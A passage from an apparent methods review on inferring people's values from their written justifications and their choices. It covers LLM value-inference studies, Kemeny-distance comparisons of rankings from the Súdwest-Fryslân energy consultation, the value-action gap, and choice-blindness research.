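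Labelling the values expressed in a text also differs from ranking a participant's values, which requires inferring what the participant believes. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of debates written by AI, uses a prompt that restricts the model to values expressed in the text and tells it, "Do not infer the speaker's private beliefs."

### Comparing inferred values with people's own accounts

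*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested the inference on 20 people in their twenties, who sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days to Day, a chatbot designed to talk like a friend. Day's prompt did not mention values, so people mostly discussed their work, hobbies and relationships. They also rated how well each of the 57 statements in a standard questionnaire described them, on a six-point scale. The questionnaire has three statements for each of Schwartz's 19 refined values. A language model then used their chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf.

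The two sets of value scores agreed moderately, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. The model matched 30.1% of the answers exactly and came within one point on 63.6%. Much of the second figure could be due to chance, because two people answering at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

Agreement also varied by value. The measure corrects for chance and penalises large errors more heavily, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.08 for the security of society and 0.01 for independence of thought. An analyst could therefore trust some parts of a person's inferred ranking much more than others.

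Yun and colleagues then showed each participant two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen people (75%) thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five (25%) preferred the model's. With only 20 participants, the share of a larger group who would prefer the model's chart could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The questionnaire was also an imperfect standard. One person who preferred the model's chart had misread some questions, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

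Participants also read several unlabelled answers to questions about wealth, community and personal topics, and rated from 0% to 100% how well each matched what they would say. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, those based on their questionnaire scores 73%, and those based on random values 51%. The chat-based answers may have had an unfair advantage because participants judged style as well as content.

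*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied how the values people express vary between relationships. Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups, and a language model rated the values they expressed in each. Before seeing the results, participants judged statements such as "I show more achievement toward this person than that one". Excluding neutral answers, their judgements matched the direction the model had inferred 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only the largest differences the model had found for each participant, so it is only weak evidence of the model's accuracy on subtle ones.

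The match was also about how participants came across, which can differ from what they value. One man said he valued achievement far more than his conversations showed. Residents writing to a municipality may likewise emphasise reasons they think suit that audience.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether interview transcripts help a language model predict people's decisions in value-laden dilemmas. A language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each. A model given the transcripts did no better than one given no information about the person, or than a rule that always picked the majority's answer. The results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. The transcripts did help identify people's personality types, so they contained personal information, but it was of little use for predicting these decisions.

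Justifications may be more useful than general interviews because they concern the decision itself. However, Liscio and colleagues worked with a finished consultation and did not check their rankings with the residents. Tests on simulated people cannot replace that check. *EAVIT* (2025) infers the values of 20 virtual individuals built from real people's questionnaire answers, but those people did not write the texts. Success on this test shows that a model can recover values from generated text, which may express them more clearly than people do.

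### What counting mentions assumes

These studies use more elaborate methods than counting, but their errors help test its assumptions. One assumption is that people mention a value because it is important to them. In the study by Koo and colleagues, a man scored high on achievement in a group chat about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed the score to the topic. In Súdwest-Fryslân, most of the leadership labels were on option o1, whose name already describes the municipality as one that "takes the lead". Some residents may have been repeating that wording, which could help explain why leadership ranked first.

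A passing remark can also mislead a model. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one man rated the importance of being wealthy as 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

It is also hard to interpret a person's failure to mention a value. Another participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. In a consultation, residents may leave out cost because they don't care about it, think it too obvious to mention, or ran out of time. Counting mentions treats all three cases the same and ranks cost below every value the residents mentioned.

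Koo and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing values that a person opposes from values that they don't mention. Their model rates each value from 1 (the inverse of the value) to 5 (a strong expression of it), or outputs "No data" if the conversation contains no evidence. In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. The same rule would leave cost and cooperation unranked for the example participant. That would be more accurate, but would not produce the total ranking that Liscio and colleagues require.

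Counting also relies on people repeating what matters most to them, but some values have more opportunities to come up. Residents mentioned cost at similar rates for most of the options, while 62% of the landscape labels concerned o4. Someone with a mild interest in cost may therefore mention it six times, while someone who cares deeply about the landscape may have only one natural place to say so.

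An average avoids rewarding repetition in this way. Koo and colleagues calculate a weighted mean of the ratings for each value, in which a conversation's weight is

w = [0.2 + 0.8 × (insight / 100)] × (confidence / 100)

The model gives both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Insight measures how much the conversation reveals about the person's values overall, and confidence measures how clearly it shows the value in question. At equal confidence, the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one. Ten mild expressions of a value average to a mild score, but they make the estimate more certain. A simple count would rank them above a single passionate one. To use an average, a consultation would need labels for how strongly each text expresses a value, but the Súdwest-Fryslân labels record only whether it does.

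### When an option harms a value

Counting also treats every mention as support. But an option can harm a value as well as serve it, a distinction that researchers call valence. Three invented comments on large wind farms show why it matters:

| Comment | Effect on the landscape | What it suggests about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| "They keep the rest of the countryside open." | Serves it | Landscape is important |
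| "They would ruin the view from our village." | Harms it | Landscape is important |
| "They would spoil the view, but they save money." | Harms it | Cost is more important than landscape |

The complaint about the village is as good a reason to rank landscape highly as the praise for open countryside, so an analyst who subtracted a point for every harmful effect would wrongly lower landscape's rank. The comment about saving money is more informative than separate mentions of landscape and cost, because the writer compares the two directly. A simple count would give each value one point and leave out the comparison.

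Some datasets record part of this information. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues note whether each argument is for or against a proposal. One argument opposes ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security. It is labeled with the value "security," and its opposition shows that the writer expects ending sanctions to harm security.

People can also reject a value itself. The annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) give the example "I never went to church", which concerns tradition but contradicts it. Annotators therefore judge separately how strongly a sentence expresses a value and whether it supports or violates that value. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier for each judgement and applied both to more than six million Reddit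 posts. They found a very negative stance towards conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of monarchy. Counting mentions alone could have made conformity look like a priority for these groups.

Because the Súdwest-Fryslân labels cover only supportive mentions, Liscio and colleagues suggest training a future classifier to label each value on a scale from positive to negative. These labels would still miss some objections, because residents could justify only the options they had given points to. A future consultation could also ask participants why they rejected an option.

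## Measuring how far the two rankings disagree

The example participant's choices rank cost-effectiveness and cooperation highest, but their justifications mention neither. To compare conflicts like this across hundreds of residents, an analyst needs a number for how far apart two rankings are. Liscio and colleagues use the Kemeny distance, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959.

### The Kemeny distance

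For two values *j* and *k*, let *x*_jk be 1 if a ranking puts *j* above *k*, −1 if it puts *j* below *k*, and 0 if they tie. The distance between the choice-based and justification-based rankings is

d(R_C, R_M) = ½ Σ_j Σ_k |x(C)_jk − x(M)_jk|

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction, and the ½ corrects for this. A pair ranked in opposite orders adds two points, a pair tied in only one ranking adds one, and a pair on which the rankings agree adds nothing. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum is 20.

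The example participant's rankings are

- R_C: v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5
- R_M: v2 ∼ v3 ∼ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v4

| Pair | Choices | Justifications | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, landscape | Cost | Landscape | 2 |
| Cost, leadership | Cost | Leadership | 2 |
| Cost, cooperation | Cost | Tie | 1 |
| Cost, self-determination | Cost | Self-determination | 2 |
| Landscape, leadership | Landscape | Tie | 1 |
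| Landscape, cooperation | Cooperation | Landscape | 2 |
| Landscape, self-determination | Landscape | Tie | 1 |
| Leadership, cooperation | Cooperation | Leadership | 2 |
| Leadership, self-determination | Leadership | Tie | 1 |
| Cooperation, self-determination | Cooperation | Self-determination | 2 |

The two rankings do not agree on any of the ten pairs. Six pairs are reversed and four are tied in only one ranking, so the distance is 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16.

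All six reversals occur because cost and cooperation rank above the other three values in the choices and below them in the justifications. The value-option matrix makes four of these reversals hard to avoid, because under it no value can rank above cost in the choices, and leadership cannot rank above cooperation. Only cooperation's position relative to landscape and self-determination could have come out differently in the choices.

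Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that only this distance satisfies a short list of axioms, as Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) recall in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*. For example, renaming the items must not change the distance, and going from one ranking to another through a third must never be shorter than going directly. But the proof assumes that ties express real indifference, whereas many ties in the justification-based rankings only mean that a resident didn't mention either value.

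Liscio and colleagues used the annotators' labels and found an average distance of 8.0 between a resident's two rankings, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The example participant's distance is therefore more than two standard deviations above the average.

### How silence looks like conflict

When a resident's justifications mention none of the five values, all five tie in the justification-based ranking. If the resident's choices rank the values without ties, each of the ten pairs adds one point and the distance is 10. This is two points above the average, although the resident has said nothing that contradicts their choices.

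Residents who write no justification can also have other distances. If a resident splits their points between large sites (o4) and storage (o5), their choice-based ranking has two tied pairs, so writing nothing gives a distance of 8, which is the average. If a resident gives all their points to o2 and writes nothing, both rankings consist entirely of ties, so the distance is 0. If the same resident explains that people should decide for themselves, the distance rises to 4, even though the explanation fits the choice well.

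Liscio and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they tried to identify the people whose two rankings conflicted most. They found that people with a large distance between their rankings tended to have written little, and concluded that large distances may not be very informative in this dataset.

The next table compares five residents who have the example participant's choice-based ranking but write different justifications. It also shows three alternatives to the Kemeny distance.

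| Values mentioned | Kemeny distance (maximum 20) | Reversed pairs, out of those both rankings order | Distance if a tie costs as much as a reversal (maximum 10) | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape, leadership and self-determination, once each | 16 | 6 of 6 | 10 | −0.77 |
| Only self-determination | 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 | −0.63 |
| None | 10 | 0 of 0 | 10 | Undefined |
| All five, once each | 10 | 0 of 0 | 10 | Undefined |
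| Only cost | 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 | 0.63 |

The resident who mentions only cost gives a justification that agrees with their choices, as far as the evidence shows. The Kemeny distance between their two rankings is still 6, because the four values they didn't mention are tied in the ranking inferred from their justification.

### Changing the cost of a tie

These measures differ mainly in how they treat ties. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give a formula that covers several of them:

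K(p) = D + p × (T_C + T_M)

Here *D* is the number of reversed pairs, *T_C* is the number of pairs tied only in the choice-based ranking, and *T_M* is the number tied only in the justification-based ranking. The penalty *p* sets how much each such tie counts relative to a reversal. The Kemeny distance is twice K(½).

If *p* is 0, only reversed pairs add to the distance. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) calls this the optimistic approach, because it penalises a pair only when there is enough information to know that the two lists disagree, and calls a penalty of ½ neutral. The optimistic approach is safer for residents who wrote little, because leaving something unsaid no longer counts as disagreement. However, a ranking made up entirely of ties is then at distance 0 from every other ranking, even two that are exact opposites of each other. Since a distance of 0 can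 mean either agreement or no evidence, an analyst should also report how many pairs both rankings put in order.

*A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) sets *p* to 1, so a tie adds as much to the distance as a reversal. That would be a poor choice here because both the resident who wrote nothing and the example participant would receive the maximum distance.

Kendall's tau is the best-known alternative. Its basic form is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. It assumes that there are no ties, which is why *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) uses Kemeny's distance instead. To allow for ties, a common variant called tau-b divides the same difference by the square root of the product of the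 numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. For the example participant, this gives (0 − 6) / √(10 × 6), or about −0.77.

If everything in one ranking ties, tau-b becomes 0/0. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018) cites this as evidence of a serious flaw, but for a resident who wrote nothing, an undefined result is more accurate than a distance of 10. A replacement, tau-x, is always defined. It rescales the Kemeny distance d, and for five values it equals 1 − d/10. The example participant scores −0.6, and the average distance corresponds to 0.2. Silence compared with a strict choice-based ranking scores 0, which at least suggests no relationship rather than an above-average conflict.

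### Deciding what silence means

Changing the penalty does not settle whether a value that someone left out should rank below those they mentioned. Romano and colleagues describe three ways to treat items that a person did not rank, and argue that researchers should report which one they used. Their subject is how to combine many people's rankings, but the same rules can apply to the distance between two rankings. Treating unmentioned values as unranked gives these results for the example participant:

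| Treatment of unmentioned values | Pairs compared | Reversed pairs | Distance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the mentioned values, and tied with each other | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Below the mentioned values, in an unknown order | 9 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Missing, so the analyst leaves them out | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The top row shows the result of Liscio and colleagues' method. In the bottom row, every reversal disappears. The conflict therefore depends on assuming that this participant left out cost and cooperation because they matter less, not because they seemed obvious.

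The middle treatment suits the consultation best if the analyst accepts that people tend to mention what matters most to them. Under this treatment, a resident who writes nothing has no pairs to compare, and one who mentions only cost has a distance of 0 out of 8. An analyst who doubts the assumption should leave out unmentioned values. Escobedo and colleagues recommend a version of this approach that divides the distance by its maximum, so that people who ranked different numbers of items can be compared. Their version gives the example participant a distance of 0.5. It also assigns 0 to anyone with fewer than two items to compare, but an analyst should record these cases as missing data.

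Another remedy is to require a minimum number of labelled justifications. The example participant would just meet a minimum of three. But residents who wrote anything average fewer than three labels, so this rule would exclude many people. It would also exclude everyone who gave all their points to one option, because they could write only one justification. Some ties would remain, since someone who mentions each value once has the same ranking as someone who writes nothing.

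Reporting the disputed pairs shows differences between problems that a single total would hide. For the example participant, an analyst could write that the choices favour cost and cooperation over landscape, leadership and self-determination, while the justifications favour the reverse. A municipality can act on that description or ask the participant about it. A total is still useful for comparing groups if the analyst reports reversals and ties separately.

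### Checking whether a distance exceeds noise

Even a reversed pair may be due to chance in what someone wrote or how a reader labelled it. If the example participant had added one sentence about the income from o6, the distance would have fallen from 16 to 12.

Resampling estimates how much the result depends on individual justifications. The analyst draws texts at random from those the person wrote, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample has as many texts as the original set. The analyst then recalculates the distance and repeats the process many times. The example participant's three labelled texts allow 27 equally likely samples, with distances from 10 to 17 and an average of about 14.2. But resampling cannot add a value that the participant never mentioned, so with only three texts it makes the result look more certain than it is.

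Small changes in the points can also change the distance. If the participant had moved six points from the market option to large sites, landscape would have overtaken cooperation in their choices, and the distance would have been 14. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) finds a more extreme version of this problem in group rankings, where a tiny error in the estimated preferences can reverse the whole ranking if people are almost evenly split. The threshold in the value-option matrix matters less in this participant's case. The five thresholds compared earlier, from 10 to 50 labels, give distances between 13 and 16.

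To test the labels, a second reader can label the same texts without seeing the first reader's labels. The analyst then measures the distance between the justification-based rankings that the two sets of labels produce. If the second reader did not find leadership in "Somebody has to take charge, and companies will", the participant's two rankings would be 4 points apart. A gap between choices and justifications is hard to interpret if two readers of the same justifications differ by about as much.

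Shuffling tests whether a person's justifications match their own choices better than someone else's would. The analyst pairs each resident's choices with the justifications of another resident who explained the same options, recalculates every distance, and repeats this many times. If the average distance stays near 8, the distances mostly reflect the matrix and the reasons residents commonly give, and reveal little about individuals.

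This check is especially important here because 8.0 may be close to chance. If a choice-based ranking has no ties and the justifications are unrelated to it, each of the ten pairs adds one point on average, whether the justifications tie the pair or order it at random. The expected distance is then 10. If the choice-based ranking has two tied pairs, which is common in this dataset, the expected distance is between 8 and 10. Only shuffling the justifications would show how much of the average reflects a real link between what residents chose and what they wrote. Researchers could also pool many people's data and use a likelihood-ratio test to see whether the same weights explain both sources.

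Siebert and colleagues do not report resampling, relabelling by a second reader, or shuffling, and neither do Liscio and colleagues in the main text of their paper. Liscio and colleagues have published their code, which would make these checks easier to run.

Replacing the annotators' labels with those of a trained classifier moved residents' rankings by 1.88 points on average (standard deviation 2.88). These rankings combined choices and justifications, so the figure does not measure noise in the justifications alone. In a separate test, two evaluators read residents' points and justifications and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made (45%). These comparisons were probably harder than average, because the researchers had chosen pairs on which their estimation methods disagreed. The result still suggests that many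 individual reversed pairs are uncertain.

### A procedure for measuring conflict

An analyst could make the decisions in this order:

1. Decide what an unmentioned value means, before seeing the results, and report the decision.
2. Set aside people with no pairs to compare, and report how many there are. Record them as having too little evidence, not as consistent or conflicted.
3. For everyone else, count the pairs that agree, the reversed pairs and the pairs tied in only one ranking.
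4. Mark the reversed pairs that the value-option matrix makes unavoidable, since they say little about the person.
5. Shuffle justifications among participants to see whether the distances in the whole dataset differ from chance.
6. For each person with reversed pairs, resample the justifications, have a second reader label them, and try small changes to the points.
7. Report the reversed pairs that remain, with the total distance beside them.

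If the analyst ranks unmentioned values below mentioned ones, the example participant has six reversed pairs, and step 4 marks four of them as doubtful. The order of landscape and cooperation is also doubtful, because it changes if the participant moves six points. That leaves cooperation and self-determination, which are 50 points apart in the choices. So although the distance between the rankings is 16 out of 20, only one reversal is worth asking about, and even that depends on why the participant did not mention cooperation.

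### Three kinds of conflict

The Kemeny distance above measures conflict between a person's choices and justifications, but their justifications for different options can also conflict with each other. Siebert and colleagues give the example of someone who justifies o1 (the municipality leads) with leadership and o2 (residents do it themselves) with self-determination. Both values are relevant to both options in the matrix, so the explanation for o1 suggests that leadership matters more than self-determination, while the explanation for o2 suggests the opposite.

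Counting mentions hides this conflict because each value gets one point, so they tie. To find it, an analyst has to check separately for two texts that each mention a value the other omits, where the matrix links both values to both options. The example participant has no such conflict. They mention self-determination for o2 and leadership for the market option, but the matrix does not link self-determination to the market option.

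This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it may appear, because someone can care equally about leadership and self-determination and give whichever reason best fits each option. The conflict arises only if the analyst assumes people always mention their most important relevant value.

People's choices or justifications can also conflict with their questionnaire answers, as in Yun and colleagues' comparison of such answers with chats. Nobody can measure this conflict in the Súdwest-Fryslân data, because the researchers did not ask residents to rate their values directly. Measuring it would require residents to rate the consultation's five values with energy policy in mind, because a general questionnaire covers different values.

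Such a questionnaire would give each resident a third ranking, but it could not always reconcile the other two. The distance between two rankings is never more than the sum of their distances to a third, so the example participant's answers would have to be at least 8 points from their choices, their justifications, or both.

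## When people's stated values and their choices come apart

Suppose a resident writes that people should make their own decisions about energy, but gives most of their points to the market and to becoming a national supplier. Suppose also that the text is labeled correctly and the value-option matrix matches how the resident sees the options. Two quite different explanations for the mismatch remain.

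One possible explanation is the value-action gap: the resident sincerely cares about self-determination, but something else, such as the expected cost, decided how they allocated the points. The other is that the stated reason had little to do with the choice. The resident may have followed a first impression and then written a reason that sounded sensible. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person believes the reason they invented.

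When a person doesn't act on a value they hold (a value-action gap), their justification is still good evidence of what they value, although it does not explain the choice. A confabulated reason may be evidence only of what the person considers a good reason for such a choice.

Liscio and colleagues name the value-action gap as a possible source of conflict but set aside the second explanation. In a footnote, they write that they do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions, which may rest on intuition, and that they treat valuing as a deliberative process that can make participation more legitimate. That aim is reasonable for a consultation, but it doesn't show that the residents deliberated.

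### How closely people act on their attitudes and intentions

Most research on the gap between what people say and what they do concerns attitudes (how good or bad a person thinks an act is) and intentions (decisions to perform it), which are more specific than values. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behaviour later. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465.

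If half of a group held an attitude and half of the group went on to act, a correlation of 0.30 between the two would mean that 65% of those with the attitude acted, compared with 35% of those without it. Knowing people's attitudes would help predict who acts, but the predictions would still be wrong for 35% of the people in each group.

Much of the correlation between what people say they favour and what they do comes from people who were already doing it. When researchers controlled for past behaviour, the correlation with behaviour fell to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

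Correlations cannot show whether an intention causes the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and then measured people's behaviour. Conner and Norman report this meta-analysis alongside three similar ones. The effects in the table are differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

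| What the experiments changed | Experiments | Effect on attitudes or intentions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, various behaviours | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Intentions, various behaviours (Webb and Sheeran) | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions to exercise | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intentions to exercise or eat healthily | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In every row, behaviour changed less than the attitude or intention did. These figures may overstate the influence of intentions, because Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments that barely changed intentions (0.07) but changed behaviour by 0.20. Some treatments evidently worked in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they could succeed. But experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57.

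### How closely people act on their values

The results for values depend heavily on which value and which behaviour researchers study. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared values with common, recurrent behaviours in three studies:

| Relationship with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
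| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

*Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* summarises work in which some correlations between undergraduates' values and behaviour exceeded 0.62, which is very strong for this field. The association remained strong when partners or peers rated the students' behaviour. But some of the behaviours were close to restatements of the value. For example, saying that you observe traditional holidays is nearly the same as saying that tradition matters to you.

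*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* covers behaviours that the researchers had not chosen for their link to values. Most single acts correlated only weakly with any value. When the researchers added up the acts related to each value, the correlations rose to an average of 0.37. A single act has many causes, and adding acts together lets the effects of those unrelated to the value cancel out.

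This matters for estimating values from choices. Even if a resident generally lives by their values, one division of points may reflect them poorly.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values relate so weakly to behaviour. If nearly everyone feels pressure to be helpful, people who care little about helpfulness will help too. The evidence is mixed. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes a test of whether the link was weaker for more widespread values and behaviours, and reports no significant relationship.

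The importance a person gives a value makes a clearer difference. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that the link between a value and everyday behaviour was stronger among people who gave the value high importance than among those who gave it low importance. An average over everyone therefore understates how far people act on their highest-ranked values. Maio (2011) also argues in *Why the famous value-action gap is smaller than you think* that environmental campaigners exaggerate the gap between values and actions. For a consultation, these results suggest that a conflict about someone's highest-ranked value deserves more attention than one about values they rank fourth and fifth.

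### Measuring the gap in environmental behaviour

In *What shapes the “value-action” gap?*, which Liscio and colleagues cite, Franco and Ghisetti (2022) used answers from 16,959 people to an international survey conducted between 1995 and 1998. In three questions measuring environmental attitudes, people said whether they would accept higher taxes to prevent environmental damage, pay 20% more for products that help the environment, and put the environment before growth and jobs. In five more, they said whether in the past year they had bought greener household products, reused or recycled, saved water, attended a meeting or signed a petition, and given money to an environmental organisation.

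Each person's gap is the share of attitudes they agreed with minus the share of actions they reported:

gap = (attitudes / 3) − (actions / 5)

Someone who agreed with all three attitudes and had taken three of the actions has a gap of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Someone who agreed with one and had taken three has a gap of about −0.27, so they did more than their attitudes would suggest. The average gap was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Regional averages ranged from 0.31 in East Asia to −0.04 in the English-speaking countries.

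The average gap depends on which actions are on the list. About half of the respondents reported each of the three household actions, but only 15% had attended a meeting or signed a petition, and 17% had given money. Without those two rarer actions, the average gap would fall from 0.18 to about 0.04. Calculating the gap by subtraction also assumes that agreeing to a tax in an interview is as difficult as doing a fixed share of the listed actions, and nothing in the data justifies that assumption. *Attitude-behavior relationship on the issue of environmental protection* (Mannoni, 2025) likewise found that consistency between concern and action varied substantially across ten behaviours in 28 countries.

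Franco and Ghisetti examined whether feeling short of time widens the gap between people's stated values and their choices. People who described themselves as perfectionists about finishing tasks had slightly larger gaps. The gap was 0.05 larger at the top of the perfectionism index than at the bottom, about an eighth of a standard deviation. A preference for jobs with good hours, generous holidays and little pressure made no significant difference.

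Franco and Ghisetti also found smaller gaps in countries where people took more environmental actions, and suggest that people imitate those around them. This result partly follows from the formula for the gap. Each extra action lowers a person's gap by 0.2, so if attitudes were the same, a country whose people took one more action on average would have a gap about 0.2 smaller even if nobody imitated anyone. The estimated difference was 0.155. They make no causal claim, and all of the actions were self-reported.

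An experiment with real money avoids some of these problems. In the first of two studies by Hoffmann, Kanitsar and Seifert (2024), in *Behavioral barriers impede pro-environmental decision-making*, 800 people in Britain and the United States played a game in groups. Each player received 40 tokens and could contribute some of them over ten rounds towards a threshold that would prevent dangerous climate change. Beforehand, players said how much a person ought to contribute, and the researchers compared this with what each player gave. They varied three features of the game:

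- whether missing the threshold harmed the player's own group or another group;
- whether a contribution was certain to count or had a 70% chance of counting;
- whether the group had three or six members.

Two months later, 658 of the same people read 12 descriptions of environmental projects and decided how much of a sum to donate to each. The researchers then carried out one of these decisions. Across both studies, people were less likely to act on their stated standard when others bore the consequences, when the effect was uncertain, and when their own contribution made little difference. People with a large gap between their standard and their choices in the game also tended to have a large gap when donating, so the gap is partly a stable feature of the person.

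However, participants stated their standard only for a neutral version of the situation. Someone who sincerely believes that people owe less when their money may be wasted would give less in the uncertain version and seem inconsistent. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from applying that standard to situations for which the person would have stated a different one.

### Which mechanisms can operate inside a survey

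People fail to act on their values for many reasons, and most of them depend on having something to do.

The most obvious reason people don't act on their stated values is that doing so can take too much money or time. Franco and Ghisetti cite work by Diekmann and Preisendörfer, who found that people act on environmental attitudes mainly when doing so takes little of either. In *What time to adapt?*, Chai, Bradley and colleagues (2014) study free time as a constraint on people who worry about climate change. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, for whom the same goal may be harder to reach. Some people have no option to act on a value, such as a household that wants to recycle in a town without a collection service.

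Habit makes people repeat what they did before, whatever they now think. The experiments that changed people's attitudes had less effect on frequent health behaviours, such as choosing what to eat, than on occasional ones, such as cancer screening. Delay also gives people time to change their minds. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among the rest.

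Unlike the other mechanisms, competing values need not involve any failure. Someone can value the landscape highly and still support wind turbines because they value low bills more. Conner and Norman report that, in six of nine tests, conflict with other goals weakened the link between intending to exercise and exercising.

Researchers can also create a gap between what people say and what they do by asking hypothetical questions. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they or similar people actually paid. The hypothetical amount was typically about a third higher than the real one (median ratio 1.35).

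In a consultation, the "action" is itself an answer to a question, which changes what each mechanism can do:

| Mechanism | In everyday life | When people divide points in a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Acting takes money, time or effort | Points are free, but people may avoid options they expect to pay for later |
| Lack of options | The service or product is not available | No option may express the value well |
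| Habit | People repeat past behaviour | People may answer by routine, for instance by spreading their points evenly |
| Delay | Intentions change before people can act | Very little, because people write their reasons soon after dividing their points |
| Competing values | Another value outweighs the one they state | The text may mention only one of several values that influenced the points |
| Hypothetical questions | People promise more than they do | Both the points and the reasons may be too generous, so they can agree with each other |

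The Súdwest-Fryslân data therefore mostly don't capture the best-documented gap, which is between what people say and what they later do. For example, a resident might give 60 points to having residents generate their own energy, write warmly about self-determination and never join an energy cooperative. That resident has a large value-action gap, but the rankings inferred from their choices and their justifications may still match closely.

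Competing values and a poor set of options are the most plausible causes of conflict between choices and stated values in the survey. Both can produce a conflict even when the person is consistent. Franco and Ghisetti's results show that environmental concern and everyday behaviour can diverge, but they provide little evidence of how often people divide points in a way that contradicts the reasons they write minutes later.

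### When the stated reason did not produce the choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

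Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by drawing on common ideas about what usually causes a preference. In experiments they described, outsiders read about a situation and guessed what would influence the people in it. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations, and both were often wrong. If participants had been observing their own thoughts, their explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

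Critics accepted many of the results but disputed how much they showed. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that participants in these experiments usually saw only one condition, so they could not discover what the researchers had varied. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are having or have just had, and go wrong mainly when asked to explain causes. Newell and Shanks (2014) offered another reading of the stockings experiment. If people inspected the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before, position affected the choice only through their impressions of quality. Their judgment of quality would then have been their real reason, even though that judgment was mistaken.

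On this reading, a resident's justification could honestly report what they were thinking but leave out an influence they had not noticed, such as the order of the options on the screen.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would explain choices they had never made. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and sometimes mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

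The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two statements each person had already rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once.

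Inventing reasons can also change what people think afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of people's answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' views had shifted towards the altered answers they had missed, and the shift was considerably larger among those asked to give supporting arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated the finding.

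Rieznik and colleagues (2017) also found choice blindness about political statements in Argentina, but with two differences. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the change, and their voting intentions did not shift, unlike those of participants in an earlier Swedish study. These results suggest that people keep some trace of their real view and that the effect is weaker for settled opinions.

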